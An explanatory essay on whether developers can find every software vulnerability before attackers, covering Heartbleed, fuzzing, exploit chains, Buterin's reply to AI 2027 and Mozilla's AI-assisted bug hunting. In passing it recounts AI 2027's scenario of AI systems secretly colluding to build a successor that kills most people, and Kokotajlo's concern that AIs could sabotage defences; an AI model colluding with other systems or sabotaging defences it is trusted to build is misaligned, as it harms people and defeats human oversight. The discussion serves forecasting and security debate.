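# Can software developers find every bug before attackers do?

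## Bugs, exploits and how software is released

Software of any size contains bugs, which are behaviors its developers didn't intend. Most are a nuisance, such as a button that does nothing or a total that comes out wrong. A few let an outsider read other people's data or take over the machine the program runs on, and developers and attackers have long competed to find those first. AI systems that search code have lately become good enough that some developers expect to find every such bug before anyone else does. How much work that would take depends on how bugs get into programs and who misses them along the way.

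### A missing check

Suppose a developer named Anna maintains a library, which is code that other developers use in their programs instead of writing their own. Her library opens picture files, and a web browser uses it to show pictures on web pages. Anna adds support for captions, each stored in the file as a number giving its length, followed by the text. Her code reserves memory for 256 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters from the file into that memory. It doesn't check that the number is 256 or less.

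An ordinary file causes no problem, but whoever makes the file chooses the number. If it is 5,000, the program copies 5,000 characters into a space for 256, and the other 4,744 overwrite whatever the program stored next to that space in memory. Usually the program crashes. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to replace something the program relies on, such as the address of the next instruction, and make the browser run the attacker's own code.

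That makes Anna's bug a vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker could use to break a program's security. (The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly, to include weak procedures as well as weak code, but people who ask whether developers can find them all mean the narrower sense.) An exploit is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve the attacker's aim. Nobody has written one for Anna's bug yet, because nobody knows the bug is there.

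This kind of mistake is common. In 2014 a closely related bug, Heartbleed, was found in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but did not check the stated length. As *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains, a sender who overstated the length got back the message and up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The paper estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The programmer, Robin Seggelmann, told the Sydney Morning Herald that he had "missed validating a variable containing a length". The reviewer missed it too, according to Slashdot's *Heartbleed Coder*, which relayed the interview.

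### What developers' checks catch and miss

Anna's change first goes through code review, in which a colleague reads it before it joins the rest of the code. Most of what reviewers find has little to do with security. Three quarters of the defects they find concern how easy the code will be to maintain, according to research cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), and reviewers pay less attention towards the end of a long change. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, dealt with security.

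Reviewers can miss a vulnerability even when they are told the code contains one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to each review a code change of about 140 lines with one vulnerability planted in it. For 80 of them it was an SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text from a user ends up inside a database command, and 52 found it. The other 66 had a missing check on a number, much like Anna's, and 14 found it. The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Seven more people found the missing check, but 45 of the 66 never did.

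These were volunteers reading a stranger's code, so a reviewer who knows the project might do better. They weren't idle, though: 37 of the 66 spotted an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted in the same change. And review does seem to be worth something. *SeRe* also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review went with fewer vulnerabilities, while adding more reviewers made little difference. (Careful projects may of course be careful in other ways too.)

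Anna's colleague approves the change. It also has to pass continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of every change before the project accepts and releases it. A test is a small program that feeds the code an input and compares the result with the right answer. Anna has written tests for a short caption, a long one and an empty one, and all pass. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, calls this a "mostly-positive" test suite. It confirms that correct input gives correct output, but an attacker sends input that no normal user would. One test with a false length would have exposed Anna's bug, as it would have exposed Heartbleed, but somebody has to think of writing it. Tools that report which lines of code the tests never ran don't help either, because the bug is a missing line.

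A developer also can't test every possible input. Wheeler calculates that a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and that a 4 GHz processor spending five cycles on each would need about 13.5 sextillion years to test them all.

Other tools use static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. These tools take shortcuts to run quickly enough on real programs, so they miss some bugs. OpenSSL's code was so convoluted that the well-known commercial tools Wheeler checked would have missed Heartbleed in normal use. He found only one tool at the time that detected it unaided, and a user described that tool as "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

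Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, so nobody has to think of the right test. Nobody has to work out the correct output for each input either, since a crash is bad whatever the input was. The method dates from 1988. Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects around the clock, had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Fuzzing is good at finding bugs like Anna's, because sooner or later a fuzzer will produce a file with an outsized number in front of the caption, and the library will crash.

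A fuzzer can't find a bug in the code that handles captions if it never runs that code. Antonio Morales, a security researcher at GitHub, found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used program for playing media files, which had been fuzzed continuously for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* (2025) explains that GStreamer had only two fuzzers, which together ran about 19% of its code. OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers by then. A fuzzer can also miss a bug in code that it does run. In one of Morales's examples, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without incident, although a single value, 4,312, would have made the function divide by zero. Some bugs need an input of more than two gigabytes, far larger than most fuzzers will try.

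Fuzzers missed Heartbleed for another reason. The bug read memory that it should not have read but overwrote nothing, so the program kept running and the fuzzers of the day had no crash to detect. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined a newer fuzzer with a tool that turns such reads into crashes, and Wheeler reports that the combination found Heartbleed in six hours. A fuzzer finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a program is free of the kinds of bug the fuzzer cannot detect.

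Skilled people who read the code and reason about it find bugs that fuzzers cannot. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), drawing on experience with the Firefox browser, reports that these people were the last resort until recently and that there were never enough of them. AI systems have now begun to do this work, and Mozilla plans to have them examine each change as part of continuous integration.

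All these methods search for bugs, and a search that finds none may have missed some. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, which is an exact written statement of what the program must and must not do. A computer checks each step of the proof.

### Release, discovery and patch

Suppose that Anna's fuzzers only ever open pictures without captions. Her change passes every check, the browser's makers include the new version of her library, and some millions of people install it. They now have a zero-day on their machines: a vulnerability that the developer does not yet know of, so that no fix exists. (Usage varies, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, avoids the term in its guidance.)

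What happens next depends on who finds the bug. A friendly researcher will tell Anna, but an attacker will probably keep quiet, since the bug is worth most while nobody else knows of it. The bug may also go unnoticed for years. Heartbleed entered OpenSSL's code on 31 December 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google discovered it two years later, on 21 March 2014, and Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently on 2 April. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic records from four sites and found no sign that anyone had exploited it before the public announcement, though this does not rule out a few quiet attacks elsewhere.

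Once Anna knows about the bug, she writes a patch, a change to the code that removes it. Her patch is a single line that rejects any file whose caption is too long. The patch for Heartbleed took only a few lines. Nearly all the difficulty with bugs like these is in finding them, so making them easier to find could help developers a lot.

But a patch also helps attackers find the bug, because they can compare the old code with the new, see the added check, and work out what happens without it. From then on Anna's bug is an n-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually fixed, but still present wherever the fix has not been installed. The first attempts to exploit Heartbleed came less than 24 hours after the announcement, and almost two months later 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several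 months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

### Why attackers chain vulnerabilities

Suppose that an attacker found the bug before Anna did and built a picture file that takes over the code displaying it. A modern browser handles each website inside a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over. The attacker's code can run, but it can't open the victim's documents or install anything. To do that, the attacker needs a second vulnerability, either in the sandbox or in the more trusted part of the browser outside it. Operating systems add other obstacles, such as placing the parts of a program at random positions in memory, so the attacker may need another bug to find out where those parts are.

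Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a post about bugs found with an Anthropic AI model, explains the company's severity ratings. A bug is rated "high" if ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A "critical" bug is technically no different, but is already public or in use by attackers. Yet one such bug is not enough to compromise Firefox in most cases, so attackers generally have to chain several exploits together. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, from Google's browser team, likewise rates a chain of bugs as critical if it gets code running outside the sandbox, but gives each bug in the chain a lower rating.

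Mozilla's engineers don't usually build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use a bug. They go by the type of crash and assume that an attacker with enough time could exploit it. This errs on the side of caution and leaves more time for finding and fixing bugs. It also means that the number of "high" vulnerabilities isn't the number of working exploits, and may be much larger.

Bugs can combine in ways that are hard to foresee. One of the bugs on Mozilla's list let a sandboxed process that an attacker had already taken over hand a wallpaper image to the trusted part of the browser, which would then open it. This is harmless by itself, but combined with a flaw in the code that opens pictures, it lets the attacker escape the sandbox. If the browser used Anna's library both inside and outside the sandbox, an attacker might be able to exploit her one missing check twice, first to take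 over the sandboxed process and then to escape from it.

And some vulnerabilities need no chain. Heartbleed handed over passwords and keys directly, to anyone who sent the right message.

### One way in against all of them

Attackers are traditionally thought to have the advantage, because they need to find only one way in while defenders must close them all. On this view, Anna could fix forty vulnerabilities in a year and still be breached through a forty-first. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compared defending a modern information system to policing the Wild West, where outlaws could attack anywhere in a huge, nearly empty territory and lawmen had to guard all of it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, still described attackers as having this advantage in 2026, but added that the balance may shift to defenders over time.

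Many practitioners think the saying is wrong, or at least harmful. Zeltser, a security writer, calls the idea that defenders are inherently disadvantaged "incorrect and counterproductive". Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security* (2018), objects that the saying divides systems into secure and insecure, which makes any imperfect defence look worthless. In his account, defenders win when breaking in costs more than the attacker would gain. A sandbox removes no bugs, but it helps by forcing the attacker to find another one. Monitoring can reverse the saying, because an intruder must then avoid every mistake to stay undetected. Exploit chains have a somewhat similar effect, since defenders can stop the attack by breaking any one link.

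Gaynor's argument is strong against the saying as a judgment of security as a whole, but weaker against the narrower observation that attackers choose where to look while developers must protect the whole program. His test can also mislead defenders, because it depends on estimates of what an attack costs and how much the attacker wants the reward. A developer who gets these estimates wrong may feel safe when they are not.

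Mozilla accepted that attackers needed only "one chink in the armor" and considered it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit. It aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste them. In April 2026, it said that this goal was too modest and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

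## The argument that developers will find every bug first

Nine months before Mozilla announced that defenders could win, Vitalik Buterin made a similar prediction about software in general. Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain platform on which a single bug can cost people a lot of money. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence, because developers will eventually find all the bugs in their code before they release it.

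### The scenario he was answering

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems help to build stronger successors. By February 2027 its latest model is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies work in parallel and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. By August, officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In the darker of two endings, the American and Chinese systems secretly agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves their goals instead of humanity's and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

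Buterin expects AI to progress more slowly than this, but he accepted the pace for the sake of argument. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that a world able to cure ageing could also filter its indoor air and detect new viruses within hours, so the attack might well fail.

Those defences would depend on computers, though. If Consensus-1 could hack into every country's systems and switch them off, the filters and sensors would be useless. Buterin therefore had to show that people could keep even a superintelligence out of the computers that matter. (He also needed local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control, and a public that it hasn't talked out of defending itself.)

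### Six premises

Buterin knew that he was more optimistic than most experts. Many of them consider cybersecurity a lost cause, a view he illustrated with *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which only ships without networked computers survive a cyberattack. He conceded that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find "lots of bugs". But he thought the advantage would shift to defenders once highly capable tools for finding bugs or formally verifying code were openly available, and that developers would then run them in continuous integration.

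Anna, the developer with the picture library, would submit her change, and the tool would report the missing length check within minutes. She would add the check, and the vulnerable version would never reach a user. An attacker could run the same tool on the released library, but Anna would already have fixed everything it could find.

Developers could come out ahead even if attackers have equally good tools, because a developer who finds a hole can close it. As Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, that denies it to attackers forever, whereas an attacker who finds a hole can use it only until somebody else finds and fixes it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, contrasted code, which people can change almost at will, with their own biology, which they can't rewrite when a new disease exploits it.

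Buterin's argument takes up only a few sentences, and some of its steps are implicit. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. A strong enough search or proof can leave a program without usable vulnerabilities.
2. Developers have tools about as good as the attackers'.
3. Developers can use these tools first, before they release the code.
4. Developers will pay for this and fix what they find.
5. The fixed code is what people run.
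6. Without an undiscovered bug, attackers cannot reach what matters.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, developers will release code that attackers can't break into, but attackers can still succeed if premise 5 or 6 is false. Two months after Heartbleed was announced, some sites still hadn't installed the patch, so premise 5 was false for them. Premise 6 is false when someone steals an administrator's password, because they don't need a bug to get in.

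Buterin thinks developers will have good enough tools because the tools will be openly available, and that developers can use them first because of continuous integration. He more or less assumes premise 1, that the tools could find every bug. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked listeners to imagine "infinitely capable bug finders" that find any bug in any code, which makes the premise true by definition. He admitted that this felt very far away, but added that AI can go from no ability to superhuman ability within half a decade.

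The argument may not require a perfect tool. Anna only has to find the bugs that an attacker with similar tools would find, not every bug in her library. But then she has to search about as hard as the attacker. If she runs the tool for an hour and the attacker runs it for a month, the attacker may well find something she missed. So the weaker the tools, the more the argument depends on how much developers are willing to spend on searching, and Buterin says little about that.

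He says almost nothing about whether people will install the fixed code. He says a little more about attacks that bypass software. He writes that hardware will also need much higher security standards and that factories making critical components should build verification into their process, so he evidently doesn't think perfect software would be enough.

### Which software he means

Taken alone, Buterin's sentence about developers finding "all the bugs" means that developers will find every bug in all software before release. He came even closer to saying this in his interview, where he said that "every single software developer" would use the magic bug finder and that the endgame would be "bug-free code, very plausibly".

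The 2025 essay makes two exceptions. Human intentions are complicated, so some flaws will come from failing to specify what people want rather than from the code itself. And where security isn't critical, developers will tolerate bugs and keep using their gains to write much more code or to write it more cheaply.

These exceptions cover a great deal of software, so the universal claim is false. Buterin argues that neither exception applies to a question like "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?" (Root access is full control of a computer.) That leaves him with the narrower claim that security-critical components will ship with no vulnerability that an attacker has the resources to find and use.

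Buterin didn't write the words about what an attacker can afford, but they fit his argument. When he discusses biological weapons, he says that humans don't need a clean victory, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a strong position. He also limited a later forecast in a similar way. According to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, he predicted in December 2025 that the saying "you can't make bug-free code" would stop being true in the 2030s for developers who prioritise security.

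Still, Buterin sets the exceptions aside too quickly. Even a simple rule like "No outsider may gain root access" requires somebody to define an outsider. Suppose a city's water pumps accept software updates from their manufacturer over the internet. The specification lets anyone with the manufacturer's digital key install an update. A thief who copies the key can then take over the pumps, even though the code meets the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, but warns that once the proofs are automated, the hard part will be making sure the specification covers the properties people care about.

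It is also hard to tell which software is critical. Anna's library only displays pictures, so it might not seem critical, but an attacker could combine a flaw in it with a bug like Firefox's wallpaper one to escape the sandbox. The restricted claim therefore holds only if developers know which components are critical and keep the rest from endangering them. Buterin points to progress on this in sandboxing and in reducing the amount of code that users have to trust.

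### The chart of falling bug rates

Buterin's main evidence is a chart of bugs per 1,000 lines of code over time, in projects that use the best security techniques. The trend is downward, and he extrapolates it. He took the figures from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

A survey like this can go wrong without anyone noticing. One study may count the bugs that testers found before release, while another counts the bugs that users reported afterwards. If a chart combines the two, the line may fall only because the definition changed. A careful human reviewer can make this mistake too, but the figures still need checking against the original studies before anyone relies on them.

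If the figures are right, they show that the rate of mistakes isn't fixed, and that programmers who try hard have become better at avoiding or removing bugs. This counts against the view that security is hopeless. The implications for any one program depend on its size.

Suppose the rate has fallen to one vulnerability per 100,000 lines. (This number is invented, and generous to Buterin, since his chart counts all bugs and most bugs aren't vulnerabilities.) A component of 10,000 lines would have 0.1 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occur independently, the chance that it has none is *e*^−0.1, or about 90%. A program of 10 million lines would have 100 on average, and the chance that it has none is *e*^−100, which is practically zero. To give the large program the same 90% chance, the rate would have to fall by another factor of a thousand.

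So the same trend could help a small critical component but barely matter to a large program. The total number of bugs could even grow. If the bug rate halves while developers write three times as much code, the total rises by half, and Buterin himself expects them to write much more code where security isn't critical.

Bug statistics also include only the bugs that somebody has found. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL throughout 2013, but no count from that year could have included it. A falling rate might mean that code has improved, or that the remaining bugs are harder to find with existing tools. In the second case, better tools could make the measured rate jump even though the code hadn't become any worse. Buterin's argument is about a much stronger searcher, and the chart can't show how many bugs such a searcher would find.

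### If a superintelligence can't write secure code

Buterin has a second argument for readers who reject the first. If the "100M Wildly Superintelligent copies thinking at 2400x human speed" in AI 2027 can't produce code without such flaws, he writes, we should doubt that superintelligence is anywhere near as powerful as Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine.

This is a fair point against people who believe that an AI could rebuild the world's economy in a few years but that nobody could secure a computer. It's a weaker argument about software in general, because it gives no reason to expect secure code before superintelligence arrives, and no reason to expect it at all for someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive.

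It also supports only premise 1, that secure code is possible, and doesn't show that a superintelligence would write that code for the defenders. In AI 2027 the most capable AI copies are on the attacker's side. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that these same AIs would be developing the defences and could sabotage them.

Failing to secure a whole program wouldn't necessarily show that the AI was weak, since securing a program is harder than breaking into it. An AI might be far better than any human at both tasks and still be unable to guarantee that tens of millions of lines of old code are safe. It could also write flawless code for a specification that left out something people wanted. Buterin's argument is stronger for a small component that the AI writes from scratch, together with a proof, because it would be surprising if a superintelligence couldn't do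 that.

### The same conclusion at Firefox

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, reached a similar conclusion from experience with one program. After an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, he wrote in Mozilla's April 2026 post that defenders could win. He wrote that "the defects are finite" and that developers will finally be able to find them all.

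Holley's argument starts with the difference between bugs that machines can find and bugs that only experts can find. An attacker could put months of expert work into finding a single bug, but Mozilla couldn't put that much work into every part of Firefox. If a machine can find whatever an expert can, every bug takes little work to find, and the attacker's advantage shrinks. Holley's team had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans could find and the model couldn't.

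The team also hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley therefore doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of vulnerability. Firefox's developers divided it into modules so that people could reason about whether it was correct, and he calls the browser complex, "but not arbitrarily complex".

Every program has a finite number of defects, but that doesn't help much if the last few take too much work to find. Holley's observations are more informative, but they don't establish that developers can find everything. A model can find bugs in every known category and still miss some in each. Holley also rates the model as about equal to the best human researchers, so one would expect it to find the sort of bugs they find, and a stronger model might find others.

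Holley's case is also narrower than Buterin's. Firefox is security-critical, Mozilla has a team working full time on its security, and Anthropic gave that team early access to the model. Holley warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside to do the same work. Few developers are in this position, so Firefox is evidence for the restricted claim and says little about ordinary software. (Buterin has since cited Mozilla's statement in support of his own view, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.)

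Most of these bugs were already in Firefox, some in code that people had written long before. New code may be different. In a footnote, Holley warns that as AI does more of the development, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs could become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Buterin expects developers to write far more code, but mainly where security isn't critical. Holley also worries about browsers and operating systems, and considers it essential that people remain able to understand them.

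## The view that cyber-defence is a lost cause

Holley and Buterin both argued against a view that many people in security hold. As Buterin described it, true cybersecurity can't be achieved, so people can at best patch bugs quickly as they discover them, and deter attackers by stockpiling vulnerabilities to use against them. Or perhaps the only safe course is to keep important computers off networks, as in *Battlestar Galactica*.

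This view combines three claims, and people who hold one of them often reject another:

1. Perfect security is impossible.
2. Defence will always cost more than attack.
3. The best policy is therefore to patch fast, to deter attackers or to disconnect.

### Perfect security

Almost everyone accepts that large programs will never be perfectly secure. *Achieving True Cybersecurity Is Impossible*, in The National Interest, shares Gaynor's objection to sorting systems into secure and insecure, and would count any progress as success. Someone who believes perfect security is impossible can still think that defence is worth the money.

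Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, calls the problem "ineradicable" in *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*. One reason is the size of modern software. In his slides, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2015), he puts Microsoft's operating system at 50 million lines of code and the software of a major investment house at a trillion. At a hypothetical rate of one vulnerability per 100,000 lines, the first would have 500 vulnerabilities and the second 10 million. Danzig also thinks the risks come from the same features as the benefits. People want software that communicates, keeps their data in one place and works with other programs, and each of these features helps attackers.

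The boldest version of this view comes from John McAfee, founder of the antivirus company McAfee. Geer's 2018 essay *A Rubicon* quotes him as writing that "any logical structure that humans can conceive will be susceptible to hacking". Taken literally, this is false. A program that only adds two numbers is a logical structure, and a mathematical proof can cover all its inputs, even though there are too many to test. McAfee adds, more reasonably, that the more complex the structure, the more certain it is that someone can hack it.

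None of this contradicts the restricted claim, which concerns only security-critical components. Danzig's goal was also limited. *White House urged to articulate new standard for vital cybersecurity* (Castelli, 2014) quotes him as writing that the United States must not let weak computer systems leave it "unable to act on a decision fundamental to our national security". A country could meet that standard even if its shops and newspapers were hacked every day.

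### Whether attack is always cheaper

Dan Geer, a veteran security researcher, is probably the best-known proponent of the claim about cost. He writes that offence perhaps has "a permanent structural advantage over defense", and that complexity increases this advantage. His earlier talk, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), repeats a joke by Chris Inglis, who had recently retired as deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Inglis said that if cyber conflict were football, the score would be 462–456 after twenty minutes.

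But Geer calls attackers' permanent advantage a "conservative assumption", meaning a cautious one. An engineer designing a power grid may be wise to assume that attackers will get in, just as a bridge builder plans for a lorry heavier than any on the road. That doesn't make the assumption true, and Geer offers little evidence that the advantage is permanent.

For *The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND Corporation study, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers, who run security at their organisations. The officers felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. Worldwide spending on security was then almost $70 billion a year and growing by 10 to 15% annually. However, these are the opinions of 18 people in 2015, and buyers of security products can feel that they are losing without knowing whether successful defence is possible.

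Danzig gives a reason to think developers can't find every bug before attackers do. Defenders can raise the cost of an attack, but their own costs rise too. Criminals then move to easier targets, but capable governments still get in. So do the "red teams" that organisations hire to attack their own systems.

The latest version of the argument is a response to AI. Micah Steffenson works at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that studies the sabotage of infrastructure. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, he describes three decades in which attackers invented something new and defenders caught up. This worked only because defenders could close the gap each time. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser. Steffenson infers that defenders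 may soon be unable to keep pace. He points out that Anthropic had to form an emergency coalition of technology and security firms, Project Glasswing, before it released the model.

Holley drew the opposite conclusion from the same model's work on Firefox. Thousands of vulnerabilities are bad news about existing software, but defenders found these first. Whether defenders can stay ahead depends on how soon attackers get similar tools and how fast people install the fixes, and Steffenson's examples don't establish either.

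His treadmill also describes some defences better than others. He mentions malware that changes its form to avoid recognition, and attackers who use the victim's own administrative tools. Libicki and colleagues describe a similar contest, in which firewalls led to tools that recognise known attacks, attackers disguised their code, and defenders began to look for suspicious behaviour instead. These defences all try to spot intruders, who can learn to look different. Fixing a bug doesn't depend on recognising an intruder. Once Anna has added her length check, an overlong caption can't get past it, however it is disguised.

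A developer can still add a new bug next week, and the pessimists have a stronger case here. Libicki and colleagues think defenders would eventually gain the advantage if software and networks stopped changing, but they see no prospect of that in an industry that depends on innovation. So the cost argument depends largely on how fast developers add bugs compared with how fast they remove them.

Even if defence always costs more than attack, defenders can still win in Gaynor's sense, by making an attack cost more than it would gain. Suppose a company spends $10 million protecting designs that are worth $50 million to it, and a rival would now have to spend $2 million to steal them. If the designs are worth only $1 million to the rival, it has no reason to try. The defence cost five times as much as the attack would have, but it was worth buying. This may be common, since Libicki and colleagues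 say that hackers usually gain much less than their victims lose.

They make an exception for attacks by governments. An organisation defending itself against a determined state intelligence agency needs a nearly impenetrable system, because the agency will spend almost any amount to break in. This is the most serious problem for the restricted claim, since a hostile state would most like to break the software that keeps people alive.

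Some people who sound like pessimists are complaining about incentives. In November 2025 Dave Aitel, a security researcher, wrote to a mailing list that "you're just not going to patch your way out of the problem". Chris Anley (2025) replied with a list of ways things had got worse for defenders. A typical program now depends on about 40 others, each of which depends on about 40 more, and in 2024 a new vulnerability was published every 15 minutes. Yet Anley thought that the old defences work and that AI gives defenders strong advantages, if they have the talent, the money and managers who understand the problem, which he wrote they mostly don't. That is an objection to premise 4 of Buterin's argument, that developers will pay for security, and regulation might fix the problem.

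### Patching and stockpiling

Patching quickly is sensible whatever one thinks about the future, but the pessimists have little faith in it. Anley expects that an organisation that tries to patch every vulnerability before attackers have an exploit for it will spend a lot and still get hacked, because some vulnerabilities are unpublished.

A government that stockpiles vulnerabilities learns of them and doesn't tell the developers. It can then use them for spying or sabotage, and rivals who know this may hesitate to attack. In his 2014 talk Geer said that if one sees the world purely in terms of power, "defense becomes irrelevant", and states that invest in offence are being rational. (He added that he found this outlook distasteful.)

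A stockpile of vulnerabilities has weaknesses as a deterrent. A government that reveals a vulnerability to prove a threat tells the developer what to fix, whereas a missile still works after its owner has displayed it. A vulnerability can also become useless without warning if somebody else finds it. And keeping it secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed, because they use the same software.

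Stockpiled exploits can also be stolen. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that had leaked from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many machines didn't have it. Within weeks other attackers were using EternalBlue against hospitals and companies around the world.

Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market, and then publish them all so that developers could fix them. This would make rivals' stockpiles worthless. He admitted that the plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are scarce, because removing one helps if there are six but not if there are six thousand. He believed that they were scarce enough, though he warned that code written by machines might change his mind. So in 2014, one of the leading pessimists thought that enough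 searching might exhaust the supply of vulnerabilities, which is close to what Holley and Buterin believe.

If they are right, stockpiles will shrink anyway, since developers will find the bugs that governments are hiding. Governments could still deter attacks with sanctions or military force. Danzig saw "some strategic stability" between states in 2015, and suggested that China and the United States have a common interest in staying out of the computers behind each other's nuclear weapons. He thought this stability was fragile, partly because attackers can hide or pose as someone else, and those who don't expect to be identified have little reason to fear retaliation.

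### How the fleet fell in *Battlestar Galactica*

Buterin illustrates the pessimistic view with a story from a 2003 television miniseries. Humans on twelve planets have been at peace for forty years with the Cylons, robots that they built and that rebelled. A celebrated scientist, Gaius Baltar, has written a navigation program for the human fleet with help from his lover. He doesn't know that she is Number Six, a Cylon agent in human form.

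According to Battlestar Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, she added backdoors while fixing over half of the program's algorithms. A backdoor is a hidden way into a program that someone has put there on purpose. The program then went out to the fleet as an upgrade. According to the wiki's *Colonial Defense Mainframe*, Baltar had also given her access to the military's communication frequencies and deployment schedules.

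When the Cylons attack, they send a command that shuts down the human warships, "as if a switch were flipped". Nuclear bombs destroy the cities. By the time one pilot hears the news, the fleet has lost about a quarter of its 120 large warships, called battlestars. It later loses most of the rest.

The *Galactica* is an old battlestar about to become a museum. Its commander, William Adama, has always refused to have networked computers aboard. The day before the attack, he turned down the education secretary's request for a network for visiting students. The ship had received Baltar's program, but Battlestar Wiki's *Command Navigation Program* notes that nobody ever loaded it into the navigation computer.

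The *Galactica*'s squadron of modern fighters did run the program, and two Cylon craft disable and destroy the whole squadron. Adama's pilots fight back in antique museum fighters that the Cylons can't switch off. A nuclear missile still hits the ship, and 85 of the crew die when an officer vents the burning compartments into space, according to Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Night 1*.

Buterin slightly oversimplifies when he says that the only ships left were safe because they used no networked technology. The *Galactica* had plenty of computers, but they weren't connected to one another. Civilian ships also escaped, and the survivors later had to remove Baltar's program from some of them.

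### Would a search have found the backdoor?

The bug finder that Buterin imagines might not have helped the fleet, because the developers were supposed to run it and one of them, Number Six, was the enemy. She was the one correcting the code, and she wouldn't have reported her own backdoor.

The fleet could have searched the program for a backdoor before installing it. A fuzzer would probably have found nothing, since Number Six could make the secret command as hard to guess as a password. Somebody reading the code would have had a better chance, because it had to contain instructions that shut down a ship on receiving a message. If she had instead disguised the backdoor as an honest mistake, such as a missing length check, a tool good enough to find Anna's bug might have found it too.

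But the reader also needs to know that the instructions shouldn't be there. A navy might well want a way to switch off a ship that the enemy has captured. Number Six's code is a violation only if it breaks a specification of who may shut down a ship, and when. This supports Buterin's belief that the tools should be openly available, since customers could then check what their suppliers send them. It also means that somebody independent of the developers has to do the checking, a step he leaves out of his argument.

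The most direct lesson of the story is to check suppliers. The fleet let one scientist and his girlfriend write software for nearly every warship, and nobody seems to have looked into who she was. Even if the fleet had checked the code perfectly, she would still have had the deployment schedules and the Cylons would still have had their bombs.

Another lesson is to avoid running the same program everywhere. Geer explains that a spare part of the same kind is useful when parts wear out, but not when an intelligent enemy has found a flaw in the design, because the spare has the same flaw. The fleet's 120 battlestars had this problem because they all relied on the same defence.

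Suppose instead that half of the ships had used a different program, and that each program had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the other. With one program, there is a 10% chance of losing all 120 ships. With two, there is a 1% chance of losing all of them and an 18% chance of losing 60. The average loss is 12 ships either way, but using two programs makes losing the whole fleet ten times less likely, and a navy with 60 ships can still fight. However, developers have to maintain and search two programs instead of one, and the chances aren't independent if Number Six works on both.

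The same worry applies to real systems. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) warns that almost everyone now relies on a few cloud companies, whose operations outsiders can't see.

### Disconnecting real machines

Adama's policy has found new supporters since AI became good at hacking. The novelist Robin Sloan asked whether the rush to strengthen defences should include an option to "just disconnect it". *The Galactica option* (Sloan, 2026) argues that people put many things online only because they could, and Sloan would gladly disconnect refrigerators, electricity substations and his car. He thinks an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, makes a system about a thousand times more secure. He gives no source for that number, which is best read as "much more secure".

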